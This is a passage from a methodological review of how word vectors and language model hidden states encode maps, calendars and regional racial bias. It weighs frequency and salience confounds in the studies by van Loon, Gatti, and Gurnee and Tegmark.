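A linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate by adding up these waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error for evenly spaced items when the slower waves are stronger. With r components, the limit on the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, so halving it takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

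They tested the theory on vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, limited to the 25,000 most common words. Co-occurrences among months and among years followed the assumed symmetry closely, and the vectors formed the predicted circle and open curve. For the 48 contiguous American states, they calculated a table using only the distances between the states' centres. Its main patterns resembled those in the Wikipedia vectors and in two of Google's language models. The comparison for states is looser because they judged the resemblance by eye and chose the two constants in the distance formula by eye too.

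The curve for years has kinks around the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute these to the large number of articles about wartime events, which would mean that heavy coverage distorts the timeline but does not create it. In Gemma 2, one of the language models, the strongest pattern for states mainly reflected the form of their names rather than geography. It picked out names with two parts, such as West Virginia and New York, so the researchers left it out.

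### Months that never meet

The theory so far relies on months co-occurring with one another. To test whether the circle depends on this, Karkada and colleagues set the joint frequency of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which makes M zero for those pairs. They describe this as removing the sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table of counts, not the text. They left the months' co-occurrences with all other words unchanged.

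Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the correct order. They also largely restored the pattern of similarities between months that the edit had removed. (This analysis left out "May" when finding the circle, because the word is also a verb.)

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more with "August". If hundreds of words vary with the time of year, they create a strong pattern across the table, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects it.

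A smaller test supports this. Karkada and colleagues built vectors from a table with only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with the months' own co-occurrences set to chance, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. A larger set of 100 seasonal words, chosen because their vectors were strongly associated with particular months, gave a very good reconstruction. The test therefore shows that seasonal words are enough to rebuild the circle, but not that a random handful of words would be.

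This result limits what can be concluded from the artificial sentences. In the journal version of *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) say that standard models need direct co-occurrences that mirror the distances between cities. That holds for their corpora, which contained only city names and two or four relation words. Wikipedia has thousands of other words that could substitute for direct co-occurrence.

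Newspapers probably resemble Wikipedia in this respect. Louwerse and colleagues note that a map built from direct co-occurrences needs about 25,000 times as much text as one built with LSA. Many of the 50 American cities are mentioned so rarely in the newspaper samples that most pairs can seldom have appeared in the same paragraph. Much of that map more likely comes from regional vocabulary.

### City names of unequal frequency

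The experiments show that text can produce a map or a circle without any signal from mention frequency. In the uniform corpora, all cities had equal counts. In the month test, the method divides out each month's frequency, and the order comes from the seasonal words. The theory's account of seasonal words also holds however frequent each word is, because its overall frequency cancels.

That cancellation is exact only for true probabilities, which real counts of rare names estimate poorly. Suppose a regional word appears in 1,000 of a million paragraphs and is eight times as likely as chance to appear with places from its region. A city with 10,000 mentions would share about 80 paragraphs with the word, while a town with 10 mentions would share 0.08. A hundred such words would give the town about eight shared paragraphs, perhaps enough to place it roughly. Frequency here affects accuracy even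 though it doesn't indicate location. The months, years and states in the Wikipedia study were all among the 25,000 most common words, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for obscure towns.

Regional words may also reflect how prominent a place is. Barenholtz looked for words whose static vectors are closest to those of places farther south or north. The southern words included "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue", which are plausible geographic clues. The northern ones included "theorem", "transcript" and "xerox", which Barenholtz does not try to interpret. They might partly reflect which places have universities and large companies that people write about. If so, a probe could pick up prominence from a place's vocabulary even when every place is mentioned equally often. Country names seem to be among the useful clues, since removing their directions from the vectors worsened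 the probe's predictions more than removing those of matched random words.

Neither experiment equalized how often real cities were mentioned. A researcher could keep, say, 50 randomly chosen paragraphs for each city, set the co-occurrences between cities to chance levels, and rebuild the map. This would remove the effect of mention counts but not every effect of fame, because famous cities would still appear in different kinds of paragraphs from obscure ones.

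## Regional scores from cosine differences

Most of the maps so far seem to contain some geography beyond word frequency, but in one study of regional differences, controlling for frequency removed most of the finding. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used tweets to score 214 American metropolitan areas on how negatively people there write about Black Americans. The score correlated with implicit racial bias and four other measures until they controlled for how often the names in their test occur.

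### The word embedding association test

The score adapts a psychological experiment, the implicit association test. Participants sort words or faces with two keys, and they respond faster when the categories that share a key seem to belong together, such as flowers and pleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced response times with cosines between word vectors. Their word embedding association test (WEAT) compares two groups of names with a list of pleasant words and a list of unpleasant ones. In van Loon and colleagues' version, each pleasant or unpleasant word w first gets a value

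s(w) = average cosine with white names − average cosine with Black names

and the score for a set of vectors is

WEAT = sum of s over the pleasant words − sum of s over the unpleasant words

Suppose there is one word of each kind. "Love" has an average cosine of .30 with the white names and .20 with the Black names, so its s is .10. "Prison" has .15 and .20, so its s is −.05. The WEAT score is .10 − (−.05) = .15, and a positive score counts as anti-Black.

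With vectors from 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.41 for names, nearly as large as the 1.50 for flowers and insects. An early draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), lists 50 names per group from the original experiment, but the published test used 32 because some of the Black names were too rare even in that corpus. To keep the groups the same size, Caliskan and colleagues deleted the same number of white names at random, which did not match the groups on name frequency. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) had only 20 names per group after removing those missing from its Twitter corpus.

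### Vectors for 214 areas

Van Loon and colleagues started from a random sample of Twitter from 2010 to 2014. They located tweets by their coordinates or by the location in the user's profile, removed retweets, and kept the 214 areas (of 384) with at least 500,000 tweets. This left 1.12 billion tweets, but the median area had only about 615,000, too few to train good vectors from scratch. So they trained in stages:

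1. Draw the same number of tweets from every area, about a million in total, and train a baseline set of word2vec vectors on them.
2. For each area, continue training a copy of the baseline on 500,000 of that area's tweets.
3. Compute the WEAT score from the updated vectors.
4. Repeat the whole procedure five times and average the scores.

All areas start from the same vectors, so differences between them come from their own tweets and from random variation in sampling and training. But updating on an area's tweets may barely change the vectors of the rarest names. A name had to occur at least ten times in the baseline tweets, and a name at that threshold would occur about five times in 500,000 tweets from an average area. In areas where Black names are rarer than that, their vectors probably stay close to the baseline.

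### Five outcomes and four sets of controls

The table gives coefficients from separate regressions of each outcome on the WEAT score. All variables are in standard deviations, so the first column contains ordinary correlations. The standard controls are poverty, education, log population, log population density, the rural share and the region of the country. Relative name frequency is the number of times the test's Black names occur in an area's tweets, as a share of all occurrences of the test's names there.

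| Outcome | No controls | Standard controls | Black share of population | Relative name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | .23 | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Explicit bias | .23 | .14 | .16 | .10 |
| Racial resentment | −.19 | −.10 | −.09 | −.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −.23 | −.18 | −.12 | −.08 |
| Residential segregation | −.19 | −.12 | −.12 | −.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns are statistically significant. Only those for implicit and explicit bias are significant when the Black share of the population is controlled, and none are when name frequency is controlled.

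The correlations were modest to begin with, since .23 explains about 5% of the variance. The first two rows are nearly the same result, because implicit and explicit bias correlate at .89 across areas. The other three outcomes have the unexpected sign. Areas with more "anti-Black" tweets were less segregated, and their white residents had less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action. These unexpected signs were a reason to doubt the score even before any frequency control.

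Controlling for name frequency shrinks the coefficients for implicit bias and racial resentment by about three quarters. It does no better than the other controls for segregation, where the coefficient is −.12 in all three columns and loses significance because the estimate is less precise. Van Loon and colleagues' statement that name frequency explains every one of the correlations is therefore too strong for segregation. Some association with implicit bias may also remain, even though its coefficient of .06 is not significant. A coefficient estimated from 214 areas typically has a standard error of around .07, so the data are compatible with values from about −.08 to .20.

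Log population was among the standard controls, but together those controls barely changed the result for implicit bias. This is because every area contributed 500,000 tweets, so larger areas did not have more text in which names could occur. The counts of names still depend on who lives in each area. Two areas of a million people, one 5% Black and the other 40% Black, have the same log population but probably very different counts of Black names. Controlling for population therefore can't replace counting the words that go into the score.

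The Black share of the population is a closer proxy. In the preprint, van Loon and colleagues report that it accounts for over half the variance in relative name frequency. Suppose it accounts for 55%, name frequency fully explains the correlation of .23, and the Black share has no effect of its own. Controlling for the Black share would then leave a coefficient of about .10 to .14, if the score and name frequency correlate at no more than .7 in either direction. The actual figure is .12, which fits the idea that name frequency is the more direct cause, though the difference between .12 and .06 is too small to settle the question.

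### How rare names could come out negative

Van Loon and colleagues explain the result with two known patterns. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and words of similar frequency tend to have similar vectors. Rare names should therefore be closer to negative words, whatever people write about those who have them. Black names are rarer where fewer Black people live, so those areas would get higher scores.

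A simple model shows when this happens. Let F be the logarithm of a word's frequency, and suppose that the cosine between words i and j is

cos(i, j) = M(i, j) + u(Fᵢ) + v(Fⱼ) + q·Fᵢ·Fⱼ

M is the part that comes from meaning. The functions u and v describe how each word's own frequency raises or lowers its cosines in general. The last term, with q above zero, makes frequent words more similar to one another than their separate effects would predict. With n pleasant and n unpleasant words, the WEAT score becomes

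WEAT = part from M + n·q·(F̄ pleasant − F̄ unpleasant)·(F̄ white − F̄ Black)

where F̄ is the average for each list. The u and v terms cancel in the subtractions. The product remains unless the pleasant and unpleasant words are equally frequent on average, or the two groups of names are. If white names are 10 times as frequent as Black names in one area and 100 times as frequent in another, the difference in logarithms doubles, and so does the frequency part of the score. People in the two areas could be writing about Black Americans in exactly the same way.

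Word vectors behave roughly like this. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their contexts. They trained vectors on the shuffled text with GloVe, fastText and word2vec's skip-gram variant. Frequent words still had high cosines with one another, and similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

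The distortion also affects difference scores. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored words by their average cosine with female words minus their average cosine with male words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. In shuffled text, where no word has any real link to gender, frequent words still scored as male.

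Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, provide evidence closer to van Loon and colleagues' case. Among names typical of ethnic minorities, they found a strong correlation between a name's frequency and its WEAT bias. (In an erratum, Wolfe (2022) withdrew a different result, on how similar a name's representations are across layers.)

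Still, van Loon and colleagues did not test the mechanism in their own vectors. They used another variant of word2vec and did not report how strongly their score correlates with name frequency. Shuffling each area's tweets before the update would test the mechanism directly. If the shuffled scores still predicted implicit bias, the contexts of the names could not explain the prediction.

### Artefact, demography or both

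Van Loon and colleagues call the correlations "spurious" and the measured bias "a complete methodological artifact". The regressions support the narrower claim, also made in the published paper, that the scores do not reliably add information about the outcomes beyond relative name frequency. Because name frequency is tied to who lives in an area, controlling for it could remove more than the effect of frequency itself.

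One possibility is that rarity alone moves names towards negative words. In that case, controlling for frequency correctly removes an artefact that has nothing to do with what people write.

It also removes a real demographic signal. The implicit and explicit measures average everyone who took the test in an area, including Black respondents, who tend to show less preference for white people. An area with more Black residents can have a lower average even if its white residents are no less biased. The measures of racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action cover only white respondents, and this difference may explain the conflicting signs. If rare Black names raise the WEAT score, as van Loon and colleagues propose, the coefficients imply that areas with more Black names have less implicit bias on average but more resentful white residents. The score predicts the outcomes to some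 extent, but perhaps because it reflects how many Black people live in an area.

Controlling for name frequency may also remove real differences in language. In areas with more Black residents, more of the tweets that mention someone named Tyrone or Latoya probably come from friends and relatives, and those tweets may be friendlier. Prejudice and segregation could also reduce how often white residents mention Black people. Name frequency would then be partly a result of what the score is meant to measure, and controlling for it would be overadjustment. Valentini and colleagues call unequal frequency itself a type of bias, but one that researchers can measure by counting words.

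Regression can't separate these possibilities, because name frequency varies with all of them. A researcher could separate them by deleting tweets at random until Black names made up the same share of name occurrences in every area, then retraining the vectors. The names would keep their local contexts, but their relative frequency would no longer differ between areas. If the .23 remained, the contexts would have to differ between areas too, though perhaps only because different people write the tweets. If it disappeared, the case for an artefact would be much stronger.

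Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for the relative frequency of the names or using vectors trained to contain less frequency information. *Anchoring race* (2026) reports that race scores built from American names generalize less well than those built from sub-Saharan African and European names.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between two names and used differences in their popularity and racial association as separate predictors. The models generally favoured more popular names and names more strongly associated with white people. Race contributed less than popularity, and both contributed less than the order of the names, with models 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first. Popularity therefore does not seem to explain all of the racial preference, although an imperfect measure of popularity could make some of its effect look like an effect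 of race.

### Latitude from "North" and "South"

Gatti and colleagues used a similar subtraction to give a map of cities the compass directions that multidimensional scaling leaves out. They compared each city's vector directly with the words for the cardinal points:

latitude score = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

longitude score = cos(city, East) − cos(city, West)

They calculated both scores for 25 European capitals, using fastText vectors in eight languages. If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, the latitude score is a linear probe whose weights are the "North" vector minus the "South" vector. No regression chooses these weights, so the probe can't learn to exploit a chance correlation between fame and latitude among the 25 capitals. It can still pick up frequency through the two words themselves. In the model above, the latitude score is

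M(city, N) − M(city, S) + v(F_N) − v(F_S) + q·F_city·(F_N − F_S)

Subtracting one cosine from the other cancels u, the city's own general effect. The difference between the two v terms is the same for every city, so it shifts all the scores north or south by the same amount and leaves their correlation with latitude unchanged. Gatti and colleagues' analysis also gives each language its own constant, which absorbs such a shift.

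The last term is the problem because it depends on the city's frequency. It disappears only if q is zero or "North" and "South" are equally frequent. Suppose that q is .01 with base-10 logarithms, and that "North" is twice as frequent as "South". A city mentioned 100 times as often as another then scores .006 higher because of this term. In Gatti and colleagues' regression, a degree of latitude corresponds to about .002, so the famous city would appear about three degrees too far north. This would create a false map only if famous cities also tended to lie in the north (or in the south, if "South" were the more frequent word), and would otherwise add noise.

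*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) notes that scores of this kind assume that their two poles are symmetrical. Valentini and colleagues tested asymmetrical poles by deleting sentences with "he" until only 10,000 of the word's 11.8 million occurrences remained. "She" stayed almost as frequent as before. With GloVe, frequent words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he", as the last term predicts. "War" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". With fastText, words of all frequencies moved towards "she", which looks more like the harmless constant shift. The results were similar for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor".

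That is somewhat reassuring for Gatti and colleagues, who used fastText. But when Valentini and colleagues deleted sentences with "she" instead, fastText behaved differently, and they have no explanation for this. It is safer to choose poles with similar frequencies, as they suggest. "North" and "South" are probably closer in frequency than "he" and "she", at least in English.

Matched poles would prevent confounding in this model, but frequency could still affect accuracy. If frequency accounts for a large part of a city's vector, the part that reflects geography makes up a smaller share of its length. Dividing by that length when computing the cosine then pushes the city's score towards zero. Replacing each cosine with pointwise mutual information avoids this, because the difference becomes

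log [P(city | near "North") / P(city | near "South")]

and the city's overall frequency cancels exactly. In Valentini and colleagues' tests, the equivalent gender score showed no clear dependence on frequency. But it uses only direct co-occurrences, so it ignores regional vocabulary, and it has the usual trouble with rare names.

Gatti and colleagues report that true latitude explains 24% of the variance in the latitude scores, and true longitude 10% of the variance in the longitude scores (both pseudo-R²). These figures understate how well the method orders the capitals, because differences between languages count as unexplained variance. The reported test statistics imply that a capital's score, averaged over the eight languages, correlates with its true position at about .78 for latitude and .66 for longitude.

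The main text reports no control for how often each capital is mentioned. The lower limit from the newspaper case applies here too. If log mentions correlated with latitude at .40, the partial correlation for latitude would still be at least .73. Under the same assumption for longitude, it would be at least .57. Mention frequency could fully explain the latitude result only if it correlated with latitude at .78 or more among these capitals. That is unlikely because London, Paris, Rome and Madrid are all well known, and Rome and Madrid lie in the south.

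Frequency may matter more in the paper's experiments with people. Gatti and colleagues showed 43 Italian students pairs of Italian cities and asked which lay farther north. Differences in true latitude predicted accuracy better, but differences in the latitude score predicted response times better (pseudo-R² of .07 against .05). They take this as evidence that language shapes mental maps. But people recognize common words faster, so even a little frequency information in the scores could help predict response times. Gatti and colleagues mention additional language-based predictors as a control, but the main text does not describe them. Adding the log frequency of both city names to the regression would test the frequency explanation.

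## Coordinates of world places in Llama-2 and in static vectors

The 25 European capitals in the last case are all famous, so their salience can't vary much. Salience varies far more in Gurnee and Tegmark's list of 39,585 world places, which includes Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea but also railway stations and counties that few readers will have heard of. Llama-2's hidden states predict the coordinates of these places very well. The study has no control for salience, but the published figures still narrow down how much salience could contribute to this result.

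### The places and the probes

Gurnee and Tegmark took the names of populated places, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia. They fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude to Llama-2's hidden states at each name's last token. They also made lists for the United States and New York City. The table gives R² on held-out places, averaged over the two coordinates, at a layer 60% of the way through each model. The last column is Garg's spelling baseline.

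| Places | Number | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | .88 | .90 | .91 | .61 |
| United States | 29,997 | .80 | .83 | .86 | .46 |
| New York City | 19,838 | .22 | .24 | .36 | .33 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the world scores by at most .02.

Two of the robustness tests bear on salience, although they had another purpose. In the first, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing gives .5. For the largest model, the error for places in the omitted country rose from .07 to .16. A probe that relied on a relation such as "more famous means farther north" would lose little accuracy, because the relation would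 carry over from one country to the next. The error more than doubled, which suggests that the probe depends heavily on cues specific to each country.

In the second test, they left out one type of place at a time, and the error rose only from .11 to .15. This is somewhat reassuring about the many British railway stations on the list. If the probe relied mainly on links between a type of place, its usual prominence and its usual region, it should have done much worse on a type missing from its training data.

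They also looked for single neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and switched some of them off. For one such neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model, the ten passages where this most worsened next-word prediction were all about climate or temperature. For another, they were mostly about Europe. One would expect these effects from neurons that track location rather than fame, but the evidence covers only two selected neurons.

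### The filter of 5,000 page views

Gurnee and Tegmark dropped every place whose English Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 page views from 2018 to 2020, or about five a day, but set no upper limit. They used page views as a proxy for whether a language model is likely to contain information about a place. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, later selected places on the same list that had more than 2.5 million views, so page views vary across the list by a factor of at least 500.

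A minimum number of page views reduces the difference in salience between regions but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that the logarithm of page views is normally distributed within two regions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in base-10 logarithms, and that the typical place has 3,200 views in one region and 1,000 in the other. A cutoff of 5,000 keeps 40% of the first region's places and 19% of the second's. Among the remaining places, the typical one in the first region has about 1.35 times as many views as in the second, down from 3.2 times. Much of the original imbalance in page views becomes an imbalance in the number of places.

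The American list also leaves out cities with fewer than 500 people. Where several cities or counties share a name, it keeps the largest only if it has at least twice the population of the next largest. This removes many of the obscure namesakes that would be hardest to locate.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how the probe's error varies with page views or population, or includes a salience-only baseline. The data for such an analysis seem to be available, since Feuerstein and colleagues filtered the released file by page views and Godey and colleagues took population estimates from it.

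### How salience varies across the world

Gurnee and Tegmark warn that their list of places is biased towards the English-speaking world because it uses only English Wikipedia. Barenholtz gives the number of places on each continent, counting only the roughly 85% of names that have a GloVe vector.

| Continent | Places | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 9,953 | 31% |
| Europe | 9,614 | 29% |
| Asia | 7,104 | 22% |
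| Oceania | 3,526 | 11% |
| Africa | 2,406 | 7% |

Oceania has more places on the list than Africa, although Africa has about 30 times as many people. Part of the difference may come from GloVe's vocabulary, which probably lacks more African names than Australian ones. The Oxford Internet Institute also describes geographic imbalances among the 478,000 place names it identified in Freebase, one of the main sources for Google's Knowledge Graph.

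These figures show that coverage varies by region, but they don't establish a confound, because a probe receives one place at a time and not the number of other places nearby. Prominence can indicate location only if individual places are more prominent in some regions than in others.

The closest measurement comes from Godey and colleagues, who counted 15 million occurrences of country names in 3.5 million documents from The Pile. They found no correlation between these counts and longitude, and only a weak one with latitude (p = .06). They don't give the size of the latitude correlation, but one can estimate it from their correlation between mentions and population, which is .52 with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻²³. An ordinary significance test gives that p-value for about 315 countries and territories. With that many, a p-value of .06 corresponds to a correlation of about .11, so a straight-line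 prediction of latitude from country mentions would have an R² of about .01.

That estimate gives every country equal weight, whereas a country with thousands of entries on the list of places counts thousands of times there. The United States probably supplies many of the 9,953 places in the Americas, and its name is very common in English text, so mentions and longitude may be more closely related across places than across countries. None of these studies reports the correlation between each place's own page views or mentions and its coordinates, which would settle the question.

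### How good a salience-only baseline would have to be

A salience-only baseline would put a town in Chile and a town in Poland on the same spot if they had equal mention counts. Large regional differences in salience don't help it much, because places within a region also differ. Suppose half of all places are northern and half southern, and the typical northern place has ten times as many mentions as the typical southern one. If the base-10 logarithm of mentions has a standard deviation of .8 within each half, salience explains only 28% of the variance in whether a place is northern or southern. It would explain even less of the variance in latitude if it were unrelated to position within each half.

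The next table shows how strong the baseline would have to be to undermine the published scores. It gives the share of the headroom that a probe recovers, as defined earlier, for Llama-2-7B's R² of .88 and for GloVe's R² of .47 for latitude. If the baseline is linear and this share isn't negative, the squared partial correlation is at least as large as the share.

| Salience-only R² | Correlation with the coordinate | Llama-2-7B | GloVe |
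|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | .11 | .88 | .46 |
| .10 | .32 | .87 | .41 |
| .28 | .53 | .83 | .26 |
| .47 | .69 | .77 | .00 |
| .76 | .87 | .50 | −1.21 |

Llama-2-7B's share would fall to a half only if salience correlated with a coordinate at .87. Nothing in the available data suggests a correlation close to that. The GloVe result is more vulnerable, since a correlation of .53 would nearly halve it and one of .69 could explain all of it.

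If no two countries have exactly the same number of mentions, a country-name count like the one Godey and colleagues used identifies the country, and a flexible regression could learn the coordinates that go with each count. Barenholtz calculated that predicting each place's location from the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of .96 for latitude and .97 for longitude. A "salience-only" baseline of that kind could therefore beat Llama-2 by identifying each place's country rather than by using its salience. Page views or mention counts for each place avoid this problem.

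Salience could matter more for the order of places within a country, because the probes do much worse there. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlate with true latitude at .35 and longitude at .23. For GloVe, the figures are .06 and .05. A measure of salience that correlated with latitude at .35 within countries would predict latitude as well as Llama-2-7B does. That correlation is plausible in a single country, but it would need to have the same sign in most countries to help a linear probe. Canada's best-known cities are in the far south, while Algeria's are mostly in the north.

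### New York City

Gurnee and Tegmark expected low scores for New York City because most of the entries, such as schools, churches and bridges, are obscure. They note that the largest model has its biggest relative advantage there, and suggest that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. On this view, a place's fame affects only how accurately a model locates it. But the city list differs from the world list in scale as well as in fame, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of obscurity.

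Garg's result raises the possibility that the models have little or no map of New York in the first place. The spelling baseline has a 95% interval of .29 to .37. The largest model scores .36, inside that interval, and the smallest scores .22, below it. As a share of the possible improvement over the spelling baseline, the smallest and largest models score −.17 and .04 for New York, compared with .70 and .77 for the world and .63 and .75 for the United States.

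Many place names in New York City contain a borough or a number, and a street number in Manhattan indicates roughly how far north an address lies. A larger model could improve by making better use of these clues. The original tests on omitted boroughs also suggest this. When a borough was left out of the training data, the error was .43 for the largest model and .47 for the smallest, close to the .5 that guessing would give.

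On the world list, the spelling of a place's name is connected to its salience. About a quarter of the original names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County", and note that many such places are obscure or would be ambiguous without the state. The possessive therefore suggests both that a place is obscure and that it is in a country with states or provinces. A probe could use this even if the model encoded nothing about the county.

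### Accuracy for prominent and obscure places

The current version of Barenholtz's study contains a rough comparison by prominence. It uses Wikipedia2Vec, a set of static vectors with one for each word and one for each Wikipedia article. An article's vector, called an entity vector, represents one particular place, so it doesn't mix Paris in France with Paris in Texas. About 89% of the places have an entity vector. Barenholtz trained each probe on all the training places and scored it separately on 5,995 held-out places with an entity vector and 695 without one. The table gives R² for latitude and longitude.

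| Vectors or model | With an entity vector | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .48 / .55 | .34 / .28 |
| fastText | .59 / .62 | .43 / .34 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .77 / .81 | .59 / .57 |
| Llama-2-7B | .89 / .90 | .70 / .71 |

Having an entity vector is only a rough sign of prominence. The vectors date from April 2018, so a place might lack one because its article did not exist yet or had a different title.

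If the comparison does reflect prominence, it is an example of moderation, since it shows only that obscure places are harder to locate. The scores count against the explanation that the probe reads only prominence. The 695 places without a vector presumably vary less in prominence than the whole list, so such a probe should have done very badly on them, but Llama-2-7B still reaches .70 and .71.

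As Barenholtz concludes, R² drops by a similar amount for every representation, but the proportional increase in unexplained variance differs. For latitude, the share of variance left unexplained nearly triples for Llama-2-7B, from .11 to .30, and rises by about a quarter for GloVe, from .52 to .66.

If the 695 places covered a narrower range of latitudes, R² would fall even if the errors in degrees stayed the same size. But the narrower range would multiply the unexplained share of the variance by the same factor for Llama-2 and GloVe. It could therefore explain only a small part of the change for Llama-2, unless GloVe's errors in degrees were smaller for the obscure places. Llama-2's errors do seem to be larger for these places.

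One likely reason is that obscure places often share their names with something better known. GloVe's vector for "Iowa's Dallas County" is an average over its words, and "Dallas" adds associations with a city in Texas. Entity vectors, where available, improve static predictions a good deal. On almost the same places, Wikipedia2Vec's averaged word vectors score .61 and .66 for the two coordinates, while its entity vectors score .79 for both, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2-7B is still more precise, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

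Godey and colleagues found a mild correlation between errors and country mentions on the same list of places, and this is also moderation. They found that errors fell on every continent as models grew, but the gap between continents didn't shrink significantly. They measured inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same error and approaches 1 when a few countries account for nearly all of it. The coefficient rose with model size, so the errors of larger models were spread less evenly across countries.

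Some of this unevenness may come from the probe rather than from salience. Godey and colleagues found larger errors in the Southern Hemisphere, and particularly large ones in Oceania, South Asia and South America. A linear probe pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of its training places, which lie mostly in the north. With an R² of .76, predicted latitude typically changes by only .76 degrees for each degree of true latitude. If the average latitude is 30° north, a place at 20° south will on average be predicted 12 degrees too far north, while one at 55° north will be only 6 degrees off. Southern places would have larger errors even if texts covered them equally well. The link between error and latitude weakened in larger models, which would fit this explanation.

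Oceania has a further problem because it lies on both sides of the 180° meridian. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours, but most of Fiji is at a longitude of about 178° and Samoa is at about −172°, so a linear probe treats them as 350 degrees apart. These errors would remain as models improve, which would raise the Gini coefficient. Comparing famous and obscure places within the same country would avoid both problems.

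### Word sets matched on frequency

Barenholtz also tested which kinds of words the GloVe probe depends on, and this test does control for word frequency. It finds the 20 directions along which the vectors of 68 country names vary most, removes those directions from every place's vector, fits a new probe and records how far R² falls. The baseline R² is .47 for latitude and .53 for longitude.

As a control, the study repeats the procedure with 200 sets of random words. Each set matches the country names in number of words, frequency (to the nearest tenth of the vocabulary), how often the words are capitalized, and vector length. The table shows the fall in R² for country names and three other categories, alongside the average fall for each category's matched sets.

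| Words | Latitude | Matched sets | Longitude | Matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | .095 | .032 | .091 | .055 |
| Regions and continents | .053 | .022 | .037 | .032 |
| Climate and weather | .019 | .008 | .004 | .008 |
| Economic terms | .008 | .008 | .006 | .009 |

For latitude, country names reduce the probe's performance about three times as much as matched words do, a difference of 5.9 standard deviations of the random results (z = 5.9). For longitude, the matched words produce 60% of the effect, and z is 2.6.

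Random words matched to country names lower the latitude score by .032, while those matched to climate words lower it by only .008, although the number of directions is almost the same. Words that resemble country names in frequency and capitalisation therefore lie along directions more useful for predicting latitude. Some of these words may be other geographic names. The directions may also carry information about frequency, as the leading directions of word vectors often do.

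In the study's first version, which used 100 cities, removing country names had a much larger effect, lowering R² for latitude by .409 (z = 25.9). That version compared country names with random directions instead of random words. This is a weaker test because 20 random directions out of 300 hold only about 7% of the variance on average, while the country-name directions hold 17% in the current data. The set of places also changed. The first analysis used 86 of the 100 cities, with only about 17 for testing, and the current one uses 33,500 places, so the smaller effect can't be attributed to better matching alone.

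Both versions apply the control to the words that define the directions, not to the places, so the full range from famous to obscure places remains in the data. The result is evidence that the probe uses information about countries beyond what equally frequent words provide. It doesn't show what would happen if the places were equally prominent.

### Subtracting static vectors from hidden states

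When Barenholtz subtracted the part of Llama-2-7B's hidden states that static vectors could predict, R² fell from .88 to between .27 and .39, depending on the coordinate and the set of static vectors.

The subtraction is not a control for salience, because it removes the static vectors' information about countries, climate and regional vocabulary along with their information about word frequency. The fall in R² therefore can't show which of these mattered. The remaining hidden states may also still contain information about salience. Llama-2 could have information about how familiar a full name is that is missing from the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. For example, "San" and "Jose" are each frequent words, however prominent the particular San Jose is.

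The same procedure would control for salience if page views, population and mention counts replaced the 300 numbers of the static vector. With three measures, it could remove at most three of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B's hidden states, so most of the geographic information would probably survive even if salience and location were somewhat correlated. A large fall in R² would be strong evidence that the probe relied on directions related to salience, though some of the lost information could still be geographic.

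Barenholtz also subtracted all linear information about each place's country from the hidden states, after which R² fell to .01 or less for both language models. Since every place in a country has the same country-name count, this also removed any linear trace of that count, and so part of salience, though that was not the aim. A new probe could still put places in order within their countries, with correlations of .55 for latitude and .53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. These are higher than the original .35 and .23, probably because the new probe no longer has to separate countries. Differences in how much text covers each country can't explain this remaining order, but differences between places in the same country could still explain at least part of it.

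### Other studies and newer models

Liétard and colleagues had the data to compare errors by population but reported only average errors. In BERT-large, an older language model, a linear probe reduced the error by .56 for coordinates and .55 for population. As with their word2vec results, the two figures are not directly comparable, but they show that hidden states can contain both kinds of information. We don't know whether the coordinate probe used the information about population.

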